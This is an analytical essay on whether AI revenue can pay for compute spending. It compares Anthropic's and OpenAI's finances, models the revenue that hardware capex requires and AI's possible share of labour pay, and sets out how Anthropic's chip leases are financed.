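Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its compute spending. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was about 13 times that of a year earlier, while its compute expense was 4.3 times as high. Revenue rose from roughly 60% of compute expense in the first nine months of 2025 to 177% in the same months of 2026. In December 2025, Anthropic's own optimistic projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion, before interest, tax and depreciation, on $4.5 billion of revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its filing shows far larger net losses, mostly because of changes in the value of bonds that convert into its shares.

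OpenAI's revenue has grown only as fast as its compute, with both roughly tripling in a year. If OpenAI's $50 billion of compute spending for 2026 is spread evenly over the year, its third-quarter revenue covered about 80% of that quarter's compute bill, almost the same share as in 2025. Its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, even though revenue grew by about half, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

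Anthropic could therefore have paid for its 2026 compute from revenue, while OpenAI needed investors to fund part of its compute. Neither company can count on its ratio of revenue to compute spending improving. Their compute spending is growing 3x to 4x a year, so if their combined revenue keeps growing at less than 3x a year, as it did in the autumn, it will start to fall behind compute spending again.

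### What $1 trillion of hardware has to earn

The owners of the hardware need a return as well. Hardware that costs K and lasts L years has to bring in L yearly payments P that together repay the price with a required return r:

K = P/(1 + r) + P/(1 + r)² + … + P/(1 + r)ᴸ

Summing the series gives the size of each payment:

P = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ᴸ)

The owner also has operating costs o each year, mainly electricity, staff and maintenance. Customers have to pay more than P + o because the AI company keeps a gross margin m, a fraction of its revenue, for salaries, sales and profit. The yearly revenue needed is therefore:

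R = (P + o) / (1 − m)

Accountants usually subtract only inference costs when they calculate gross margin, and count training as a research expense. Since the same hardware runs both training and inference, m has to be the margin after all compute. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its compute expense, so m was 42%.

This example assumes $1 trillion of capex, a required return of 10%, Anthropic's 42% margin and operating costs of $24 billion a year, based on Epoch AI's ratio of operating costs to capex for a one-gigawatt data centre.

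| Useful life | Yearly repayment | Repayment plus operating costs | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $402 billion | $426 billion | $732 billion |
| 6 years | $230 billion | $253 billion | $436 billion |

You and Bye cite an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the entire generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. By that estimate, one year's capex of $1 trillion would require two to four times current AI revenue, depending on how long chips stay worth running, which depends on how soon much better ones appear.

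The hardware's useful life affects the revenue needed more than the required return does. Raising the return from 10% to 20% increases the revenue needed by 17% for three-year hardware and 28% for six-year hardware, while halving the life from six years to three increases it by 68%. The table somewhat overstates the revenue needed because it uses the chips' useful life for the buildings too. If the buildings and electrical works last 15 years, the revenue needed falls to about $560 billion with servers that last three years, or $370 billion with servers that last six.

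However, companies spend on capex every year, so the revenue needed to support it accumulates. If the four hyperscalers keep growing their capex 1.7x a year, they will have bought about $2.6 trillion of equipment and buildings between 2024 and 2027. If these assets last six years, all of them would still be in use in 2028 and would require about $1.1 trillion of revenue that year. If they last three years, only the purchases from 2025 to 2027 would still be in use, but they would require $1.7 trillion. AI revenue was $200 billion in August 2026, and would have to grow 2.5x a year to reach the lower figure by mid-2028 or 3.1x a year to reach the higher one. At 2x a year, it would reach only about $750 billion by then.

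This rough test is too strict in one respect, because some of the capex is not for AI and much of the AI hardware earns revenue outside the leading laboratories. Those laboratories probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. The test is too lenient in another respect, because it leaves out the capex of Oracle and other owners. The required growth of 2.5x to 3.1x is close to the actual pace of late 2026, so there is little margin. After 2028 the test becomes easier to meet, because once revenue has caught up, it only has to grow as fast as capex.

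An analysts' forecast from November 2025, SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025), was more pessimistic. It put cumulative capex at nearly $4 trillion and cumulative AI revenue at just under $2 trillion by 2030, with break-even on a run-rate basis around 2032. Its revenue estimates now look too low. It gave Google and Anthropic together about $130 billion in 2030, but Anthropic alone was at $81 billion within a year of the forecast. Its capex estimate now looks low as well, so it is unclear whether faster revenue growth has brought break-even closer.

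### How strong the demand is

For much of 2026, demand for AI seems to have exceeded what developers could supply. In May, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and that developers charge for, appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity for inference. Axios reported that Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. Supply has since increased, and in November Epoch AI estimated that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year. The underlying 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x, and more efficient inference accounts for the rest.

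A shortage shows that demand exceeds supply at current prices, but it may not last. A shortage does not seem to explain why OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn, because consumers and businesses both increased their spending less than the company had expected. Its run rate at the end of November was nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter.

Anthropic's customer data are stronger. At the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each paid it at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from about 950 a year earlier. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers as a group were spending around nine times as much as a year before. Companies rarely increase spending this much on a product they don't find useful. But this kind of growth comes from firms moving from trials to wide use, which each firm can do only once.

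Surveys also suggest that large companies will keep buying AI. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports a survey of 180 senior technology executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Of these, 73% expected their AI budgets to rise over the next year and none planned a cut, although many expected to wait years for a payoff. The survey took place between May and July, before the autumn slowdown. The 73% figure also doesn't show how much budgets will rise. It would include a company planning a 20% increase, but the payback calculation requires customers' total spending to more than double every year.

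Investors were less confident than the buyers. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, which PYMNTS also cites, 52% expected at least one AI hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months.

### Why revenue could disappoint

Price competition is the most immediate threat. A price cut lowers revenue unless usage grows enough to make up for it, which so far it often has. OpenAI cut prices aggressively in 2026, and its revenue still rose by nearly half in the third quarter. Developers also have room to cut prices because inference is getting cheaper. Epoch AI's figures imply that a given amount of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A developer could then lower its prices by about 43% a year and still earn as much per unit of compute, provided customers used all the extra capacity. Deeper cuts would reduce the margin that pays for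 training.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make such cuts more likely. Khaleej Times cites a study by the consultancy Capgemini in which 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more of these models over the next year because AI costs were exceeding budgets. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that cheap open-weight models have often replicated the capabilities of expensive ones in less than a year. If customers can get a nearly free equivalent within a few months, developers have little time to earn back the cost of a frontier model.

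Fogelson and colleagues worked out when such a gap closes for good. They compare a frontier developer, whose effective compute grows by a factor b each year, with a rival on a fixed budget, whose effective compute grows by a smaller factor a thanks to better chips and algorithms. If P(C) is the performance that an amount of compute C delivers, and both start from C₀, the gap after t years is:

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

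The performance gap between the frontier model and the cheap model always shrinks to zero if performance has a ceiling. Without a ceiling, it does so only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, which barely grows. For example, a software engineer who checks an agent's work every few hours cares about its success rate, which cannot exceed 100%, so the cheap model eventually does just as well. But an engineer who wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible will keep gaining from the frontier model.

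Frontier revenue should therefore last longest in work where customers always want more capability, and shortest in routine tasks. OpenAI's prices fit this pattern. In October 2026 it introduced GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for tasks such as invoice processing and data entry, at half the price of two of its other models. Customers were also still buying the newest flagships. In September, the month OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Reuters cited data from Ramp, an expense-management company. Astra accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending Ramp tracked, and Anthropic's Claude Fable for about 8%.

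AI products may also take revenue from the companies that fund the compute. When someone asks a chatbot a question instead of typing it into Google, Alphabet can lose an advertising sale, and advertising helps pay for its data centres. Such revenue moves money between AI investors without adding much to the total. The effect still looks small next to the revenue in the table. Advertising in ChatGPT, which competes most directly with search, had reached $3 billion a year by late 2026, and about 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from business customers. The effect would grow if OpenAI came to depend on advertising for growth.

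The objection about circular revenue is that AI companies and their suppliers pass money back and forth. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Microsoft buys many of its chips from Nvidia, so part of the money can return to both investors as sales without any outside customer paying for AI.

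Such deals inflate the suppliers' revenue, not Anthropic's, because a company does not book an investment as revenue. Anthropic's customers paid it $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, well above its $18.8 billion compute bill, so its spending did not depend on these deals. Some of those customers are AI companies themselves. Meta, one of the largest, has been looking to use Anthropic's models less as it develops its own. Exponential View's market total removes the double counting that would result from including both a start-up's sales and what it pays for a model.

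The objection is stronger for OpenAI. Close to half of its $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, and its revenue did not cover its compute costs. OpenAI therefore pays Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia partly with investors' money, which would stop if those investors lost confidence. The suppliers would then lose sales just as their stakes in AI companies fell in value. Markets already react to this risk. OpenAI's flat revenue contributed to a technology sell-off in which South Korea's main share index fell 5.2% in a day, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*.

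The longest-running doubt is whether AI makes its buyers more profitable. Using data from MIT and the survey firm Enterprise Technology Research, SiliconANGLE estimated that the percentage of companies with sustained returns from AI at scale was between the single digits and the low teens. Its analysts attribute this to the "productivity J-curve", a pattern that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors described for earlier technologies. Companies first spend on training staff and reorganising work, which lowers measured productivity, and the gains arrive later, as with electricity, where the boom took about 30 years to come.

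That defence is stronger for the technology than for its investors. Factories could wait decades for the benefits of electricity, but a chip bought in 2026 has to earn back its price by about 2032 at the latest. The figures on returns predate most of the growth in coding agents, and Anthropic's customers have since increased their spending so quickly that they must already be getting some benefit. Much of that growth comes from software development, where a company can use agents without first reorganising everything else. Other kinds of office work may need more of the slow reorganisation that Brynjolfsson describes, and AI revenue would then grow too slowly to repay hardware that lasts three to six years.

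## How far revenue could rise if AI automates work

AI revenue of about $200 billion a year is far too small to support growing compute spending through the 2030s. The estimates here again assume that hardware lasts six years, investors require a 10% return and AI companies keep Anthropic's 42% margin. Capex that stayed at $1 trillion a year would eventually require $2.6 trillion of revenue a year, because six years of purchases would be in use at once. If capex instead grew 1.3x a year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would require about $9.4 trillion of revenue in 2035, or $42 trillion if it grew 1.7x a year.

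The largest pool of money that AI companies could draw on is the pay of people whose work AI can do.

### The pay AI could compete for

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the pay of all the world's workers at around $50 trillion a year. AI companies could not compete for all of it, because statistics on labour income usually include the earnings of the self-employed, as Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains for International Labour Organization (ILO) figures. A farmer working his own land, for example, earns labour income but has no payroll to spend on AI instead.

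Without robots, AI can do only the work that people do at a computer. Revenue from that work is the product of four terms:

AI revenue = labour pay × share earned at a computer × share of that work AI does × share of the replaced pay that goes to AI sellers

If labour pay grows 5% a year, the rate the earlier calculations used for world output, it will be about $80 trillion in 2035. This is slightly high, because UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024) reports that productivity grew five percentage points more than labour income over the period the ILO studied. The other three terms are assumptions. Office workers are a minority of the world's workforce but earn more than average, so computer work should account for a larger share of pay than of jobs.

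| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour pay in 2035 | $80 trillion | $80 trillion | $80 trillion |
| Share earned at a computer | 25% | 30% | 40% |
| Share of that work AI does | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Share of replaced pay that goes to AI sellers | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| AI revenue in 2035 | $0.4 trillion | $2.4 trillion | $11.5 trillion |

The low case is only twice 2026 revenue, and AI companies would pass it in 2027 if their revenue kept growing at the recent rate of 2.5x a year. The middle case roughly supports capex that stays at $1 trillion a year. Only the high case supports capex that grows 1.3x a year until 2035. No case comes near the $42 trillion in revenue needed for capex to grow 1.7x a year. That amount is more than half of the pay of all workers, including nurses and builders.

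The high case is 29 times the low one. Most of that gap comes from how much work AI does and how much sellers can charge for it, and very little from the share of pay earned at a computer. Sellers could also earn money from AI doing work nobody was paid to do before, so revenue could exceed the high case.

### What sellers keep and what users keep

Epoch AI argues in *AI in 2030* that AI would be worth trillions of dollars if it significantly raised productivity across the economy. AI companies' share of that value depends on competition. If several developers can do a job equally well, each will undercut the others until the price approaches the cost of running the model.

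Lower prices don't reduce revenue by the same proportion, because customers buy more. Let p be AI's price for a task as a fraction of what a person used to cost, and let σ be the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Then:

spending on the task / old pay for the task = p × p^(−σ) = p^(1−σ)

Suppose σ is 0.6, close to the value in *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy. AI sellers then receive 40% of the old pay if AI costs a tenth as much as a person, 20% if it costs about a fiftieth, and 10% if it costs about a three-hundredth. The middle case above therefore allows for very steep price cuts. But if competition pushes prices down to running costs, the revenue covers only the chips that serve customers and leaves nothing for training the next model.

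AI can save customers a lot of money while bringing its sellers little revenue, or the reverse. If a seller charges $80 for AI work worth $100, the customer saves $20. At a price of $5, the customer saves $95. In computing, most of the gain has gone to users. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who notes that a desktop now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Neither users' productivity nor computer makers' wealth has grown by that factor.

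### How GATE links compute to growth

The cases above fix the economy's growth in advance, whereas GATE lets AI change it. In the model, investment buys compute, compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more compute.

The stock of computing hardware, Q, grows with purchases and shrinks as chips go out of use:

dQ/dt = I × H − δ × Q

I is spending on new hardware minus the extra costs of expanding quickly, H is compute per dollar, and δ is the share of the compute stock lost each year. "Effective compute" is the stock multiplied by software efficiency. Better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware helps only new purchases.

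The effective compute C used in the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. Letting a model compute for longer while it answers raises C further, within limits. If T is the amount needed to automate all work, and automation picks up Δ powers of ten below T, the share of tasks AI can do in that range is:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (1 − log₁₀(T/C) / Δ)

Here f₀ is the share of tasks automated at the start, and each tenfold increase in compute automates the same additional share. If Δ were 5, it would take five such increases to automate everything.

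The compute that training doesn't use runs "digital workers". Their number on a task, N, is the compute assigned to that task divided by the compute needed to match one person. They add to the human workers, L:

work done on task i = Lᵢ + Nᵢ if AI can do the task, and Lᵢ if it cannot

GATE then combines the work Jᵢ done on all tasks into a single quantity J, and J into output Y:

J = (∫ Jᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0

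Y = A × J^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

K is other capital, such as factories; F is a fixed resource, such as land; and A is a constant productivity term. Because ρ is negative, extra work on one task helps less and less unless work on the others rises too.

An imaginary "social planner" divides each year's output between consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research and other capital. The planner chooses the split that makes people best off over time, giving later consumption less weight than current consumption.

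The importance of bottlenecks follows from these equations. Suppose AI supplies unlimited work on a share f of tasks, and measure J relative to its level without AI. It rises to (1−f)^(1/ρ − 1) if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, or to (1−f)^(1/ρ) if they can't. With GATE's default ρ of −0.65, other capital held constant, and an assumed exponent of 0.6 on J, output would multiply as follows:

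| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers change tasks | Displaced workers cannot change tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 50% | 2.9x | 1.9x |
| 90% | 33x | 8.4x |

Because of bottlenecks, unlimited free labour on half of all tasks would not quite triple output. Over ten years, that increase would still mean growth of 11% a year, several times the usual rate. Potlogea and Ho, who worked on GATE, found that growth in the model could exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. They then added three kinds of friction: developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors who are unsure how far automation will go, and workers who cannot change tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks.

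### The $25 trillion result

In GATE's default run, the world invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, whereas actual AI capex is approaching 1%. Potlogea and Ho attribute the result to the value of full automation, which would let AI take over much of the $50 trillion that workers earn each year. Even huge early spending can therefore pay off if it makes full automation arrive sooner. Ignoring interest, spending $25 trillion would be worthwhile if it brought full automation forward by six months.

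An Epoch AI article calls the $25 trillion figure dubious because investors facing uncertain returns increase their spending in steps. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, calls a similar result, nearly $20 trillion a year, unrealistic because the model assumes AI can replace human labour in every task without robots or other equipment.

Potlogea and Ho tried to lower their model's figure for initial investment. Counting only a tenth of the benefit of research barely changed it. Adding a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks lowered it to about 15% of world output, still far above the actual level. They suggest that investors may also fear regulation or taxes, or may see flaws in the model, but they could not find the main cause of the gap. They still conclude that the world may be investing too little.

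The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, recommended publishing it but criticised its fixed value of ρ. AI that helps experienced staff today might supervise or replace them later, so how much people and AI complement each other should change over time. He also wanted more discussion of new tasks that might appear as AI takes over old ones, and of the taxes, subsidies and other distortions that make real investment differ from a planner's choices.

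Assuming a planner is the biggest problem for estimating compute budgets, because a planner counts every benefit that AI brings to users, while a developer can borrow only against what users will pay. However, Golub mentions that companies may overinvest for a time to win a near-monopoly, which would raise spending.

GATE also ignores AI's effect on research outside AI, which would make its projections more aggressive. Its investment figure suggests that automation could be valuable enough to justify far more spending than today's, though the figure is not useful as a forecast. Spending is therefore more likely to be limited by doubts about achieving automation and by how little of its value sellers can keep.

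### The economists' case for slow growth

Many economists expect much smaller effects. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates them with a version of Hulten's theorem:

gain in productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI affected 5% of tasks and made them 15% cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.75%. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. It also cites Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of his inputs and estimated 0.7 points a year.

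The formula's accuracy depends on its two inputs, which Acemoglu took from existing studies of what AI could do. The formula also works best for small changes, so it suits making office tasks cheaper better than automating whole occupations. AI revenue could be high even if productivity gains are small, because sellers could keep most of the savings, but it could not be high if AI did only a small share of tasks. If AI did 5% of the world's paid work in 2035 and sellers received 20% of what workers had been paid for it, their revenue would be $0.8 trillion, a third of the middle case.

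Jones and Tonetti make a different argument, based on "weak links". If every task is essential, the scarcest task limits total output, even with infinite amounts of everything else. They estimated which tasks US businesses had automated since 1950 and found that machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. But most productivity growth came from giving machines more tasks. If automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of later productivity growth would have disappeared.

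They then simulated future growth. If AI continues the pattern of automation in the whole private business sector, US growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. The results are preliminary, and they dated past automation by asking ChatGPT, a method they call "heroic". But if either simulation is roughly right, growth will accelerate decades too late to pay for chips bought in 2030.

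Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large economic gains will come only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit total output. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies checking AI's work as the last weak link. Even if AI did 99% of the execution, the 1% that people had to oversee would hold back growth.

In GATE's equations, automating 99% of tasks allows output to rise about 70-fold even if displaced workers cannot take up the remaining tasks. A last human bottleneck would prevent infinite output but allow decades of very fast growth first. The two sides differ mainly on how quickly AI will reach near-full automation. Jones and Tonetti project automation from its historical pace, while GATE ties it to compute, which has grown much faster. A model by Davidson and colleagues, described in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026),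 also allows growth to explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks.

The pace of automation in Jones and Tonetti's approach seems too slow for computer work, since AI agents have improved much faster than past machines did. It is more convincing for the whole economy, where a lot of work is physical. Adoption adds a further delay, which GATE leaves out, because companies may take years to use a capability that already exists. The revenue cases count only the share of work that AI actually does in 2035.

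### What output figures show so far

World output data do not yet show faster growth. The UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth* reports that real output per person grew 2.0% in 2023 and 1.9% in 2024, and that growth was forecast to stabilise afterwards. In GATE's default run, the world economy grows 23% in 2027. The hosts of Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* reacted to that figure with disbelief, and Potlogea and Ho also consider it extremely unlikely.

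These figures are evidence against GATE's default path, but they can't show whether AI will eventually speed up growth. AI revenue is less than 0.2% of world output. Even if AI were worth twice what customers pay for it, its total value would be about 0.3% of world output, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation in growth. The economy would therefore look the same in 2026 whether a slow acceleration was beginning or AI was never going to have much effect.

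US GDP is also hard to interpret because building data centres raises it before anyone uses them. The four hyperscalers plan to spend about $300 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, equal to 1% of the US economy. Some of that goes to imported chips and foreign sites, which do not raise US GDP. The rest can lift growth for a year or two even if AI does not make workers more productive.

### How fast the economy would have to grow

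AI revenue can grow faster than the economy for some years by taking a rising share of what employers now spend on pay. Once that share stops rising, revenue and the compute spending it supports can grow only as fast as the economy.

Even if AI reached the middle case's shares of work and pay immediately, revenue would be too low by 2030 to support capex growth of either 1.3x or 1.7x a year. With the high case's shares, revenue would be enough until about 2036 at 1.3x and until 2033 at 1.7x.

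Spending can outgrow today's economy for longer than that only if AI makes the economy grow faster. If capex grows 1.3x a year, the economy would have to grow 30% a year to keep capex at a constant share of output. Potlogea and Ho use that rate to define "explosive growth". With slower economic growth, capex would still rise as a share of output, but less quickly. If the economy grew 12% a year from 2027 instead of 5%, capex rising 1.3x a year would pass 5% of world output in 2040 instead of 2036. If capex doubled every year, even 20% economic growth would delay that point only from 2030 to 2031. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) similarly concludes that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, growing it 4x a year would require capex to more than double annually, which is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

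The high case would produce some of that growth. In it, AI does 36% of all paid work, measured by pay, which GATE's equations imply would raise output by 50–100%. Spread over the nine years to 2035, this increase would add about 5 to 8 percentage points to annual growth, bringing the total to 10–13%. Capex could then keep rising 1.3x a year until about 2040 before passing 5% of world output.

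## Borrowing and outside capital

If a chip stays in use for five or six years, the revenue it generates can cover its price over that time, so spending on chips can exceed AI revenue for as long as investors are willing to wait. The hyperscalers mostly spend cash from their older businesses and sell bonds when that runs short. Anthropic and OpenAI have no older businesses, so they sell shares, borrow from private credit funds (which lend institutions' money to companies without a public bond sale), or lease chips from companies whose debts a supplier has agreed to back.

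### What shareholders have put in

Shareholders are the most patient investors because a company never has to repay them. Anthropic closed its initial public offering on 20 November 2026. It received $91.6 billion before fees, according to Anthropic (2026), and another $26.0 billion from private share sales to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and three other chip companies. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold the offering at $83 a share, above its range of $70 to $78, after investors asked for several times the number of shares available.

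At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). The new money raises that to about $264 billion. Anthropic has committed to spend just over $70 billion on compute in the next 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Without using any revenue, it could cover the first year's commitments almost four times over, or nearly 60% of everything due by 2030.

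Anthropic has so far spent little of its investors' money. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised by the middle of 2026 and $131 billion still on hand, with positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. The money has mainly made the company's promises to pay for future compute believable.

OpenAI needs shareholders' money more, because its revenue does not cover its compute costs, but it has not yet listed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would not go public in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Business Today says his reason was safety concerns. The Business Times expects a listing as early as 2027.

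Share sales on this scale are hard to repeat. Investors paid $118 billion for about 8% of Anthropic at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If slower growth halved the valuation, existing owners would have to give up about 16% of the company to raise the same sum.

### How Anthropic leases chips it did not buy

In November 2025, Anthropic announced it would invest $50 billion in American compute infrastructure. Its revenue was then below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing for that plan. About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom.

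None of the companies wanted to buy the chips itself. Anthropic had no credit rating and banks would not lend it enough, while Google and Broadcom wanted to keep the hardware off their balance sheets, according to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*. They instead used a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this transaction. It borrows from investors led by Apollo, a large investment firm, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt, and the racks are collateral in case the rent stops.

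Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment that secures it. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. The debt in this deal, known as Big Sky, has three tranches, which differ in who gets repaid first:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
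| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

At the average interest rate of about 6%, five equal yearly payments on $34.5 billion would be $8.2 billion each, by the repayment formula used earlier for $1 trillion of hardware. In the first year, Anthropic gets the use of all the chips for 24% of their price.

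Leasing on these terms lets spending rise ahead of revenue, but it works best while purchases are growing. If a developer leases all its chips this way and triples its purchases every year, its lease payments each year equal about 35% of the value of that year's purchases. If purchases then stop growing, the payments keep rising for four years, until they reach 119% of yearly purchases.

### What the gap between 5.75% and 8.5% measures

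The B investors receive 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 investors. The A2 investors have Broadcom's backing, but they also get repaid first, which would lower their rate even without a guarantee. Epoch AI therefore treats 2.75 points as an upper limit on what the backing is worth to them. The rates also changed during the negotiations. Semafor's early report, *Anthropic needs a co-signer*, gave 4.75–5% for the backed debt and 8.75–9% for the rest, a gap of about four points.

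The gap also doesn't show whether anyone would have lent Anthropic the other $30 billion without a guarantee. Many insurers and pension funds buy only investment-grade debt, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Broadcom's guarantee made the senior debt investment grade, according to Capacity's *How Google's $150bn Anthropic chip deal reshapes AI finance*. CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating* reports that the rating agency KBRA gave the B tranche BB+, one notch below investment grade. KBRA used a scoring system because it had too little financial data for a full model.

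The higher interest rate by itself would have been affordable. At 8.5% on the whole $34.5 billion, Anthropic's yearly payment would rise 7%, from $8.2 billion to $8.8 billion. Broadcom's backing probably affects how much Anthropic can borrow much more than it affects what Anthropic pays.

### Who loses if Anthropic stops paying

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 investors, and Broadcom makes up what they are still owed, up to $29 billion. The B investors get only what is left. Anthropic would lose the chips and the revenue they bring in, so it would probably stop paying only if it were close to running out of money.

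The losses depend on what used racks are worth. The estimates below assume that Anthropic repays every tranche evenly over five years and that the racks normally lose 28% of their value a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues used for AI chips. The last two columns halve the resale price, as might happen if Anthropic failed in a general slump.

| Years after delivery | Debt left | Broadcom pays, normal price | B investors lose, normal price | Broadcom pays, half price | B investors lose, half price |
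|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $27.6 billion | Nothing | $2.8 billion | $11.6 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 2 | $20.7 billion | $0.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $9.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 3 | $13.8 billion | Nothing | $0.9 billion | $5.6 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 4 | $6.9 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $1.4 billion | $0.9 billion |

If Anthropic alone failed and other developers still wanted its chips, the B investors would absorb almost all of the loss. Broadcom's guarantee would become expensive if demand for AI chips collapsed, and Broadcom would be losing sales at the same time.

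### The buildings and Google's guarantee

Anthropic's chips will go into five data centres, which project companies are financing with about $15.2 billion of debt. The sites have 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Anthropic pays Fluidstack, a cloud company. Fluidstack pays rent to the project companies, which use it to repay the lenders. Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

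At the Lake Mariner site, for example, if the tenant misses rent, Google can pay it and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf. Google's support starts only when the lease does, so TeraWulf bears the risk of construction delays. The $3.2 billion of debt at Lake Mariner pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2-rated debt on the chips. Epoch AI attributes the difference to construction risk and the limits on Google's support. The buildings should hold their value longer than chips, and another tenant could use them. If only Anthropic failed, Google might lose little, but it would be left paying rent on sites it may not need.

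### Larger deals with more conditions

On 26 October 2026, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to put $63 billion into another vehicle that will lease Broadcom chips to Anthropic, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) reports that about $43.5 billion of this is senior debt. Broadcom does not back the remaining $19.5 billion or so, which is 31% of the total, compared with 13% in Big Sky.

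In this deal, called North Star, Broadcom covers the difference between 72.5% of the lease payments still due and the value of the racks. Broadcom expects its maximum liability to be $43 billion, falling to zero over about five years as Anthropic pays, according to TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Broadcom, 63 miliardi per Anthropic*. Broadcom thinks it is unlikely to have to pay.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay rent on Broadcom's chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found in the contracts that Broadcom accepts notes in place of rent rather than lending cash, and adds the interest to the debt every quarter. At 9%, each $1 billion grows to $1.56 billion if it stays unpaid for five years. According to UA.News, if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, or $1.90 billion after five years,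 and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. This funding therefore becomes more expensive, or disappears, when Anthropic's revenue falls short and it would need the money most.

Anthropic can issue a combined $77 billion more of convertible notes to Amazon, Broadcom and Google, and it has a $15 billion credit line from banks, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). Its signed leases that have not yet started grew from about $50 billion to $321 billion in the first half of 2026.

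### How much cash the hyperscalers have left

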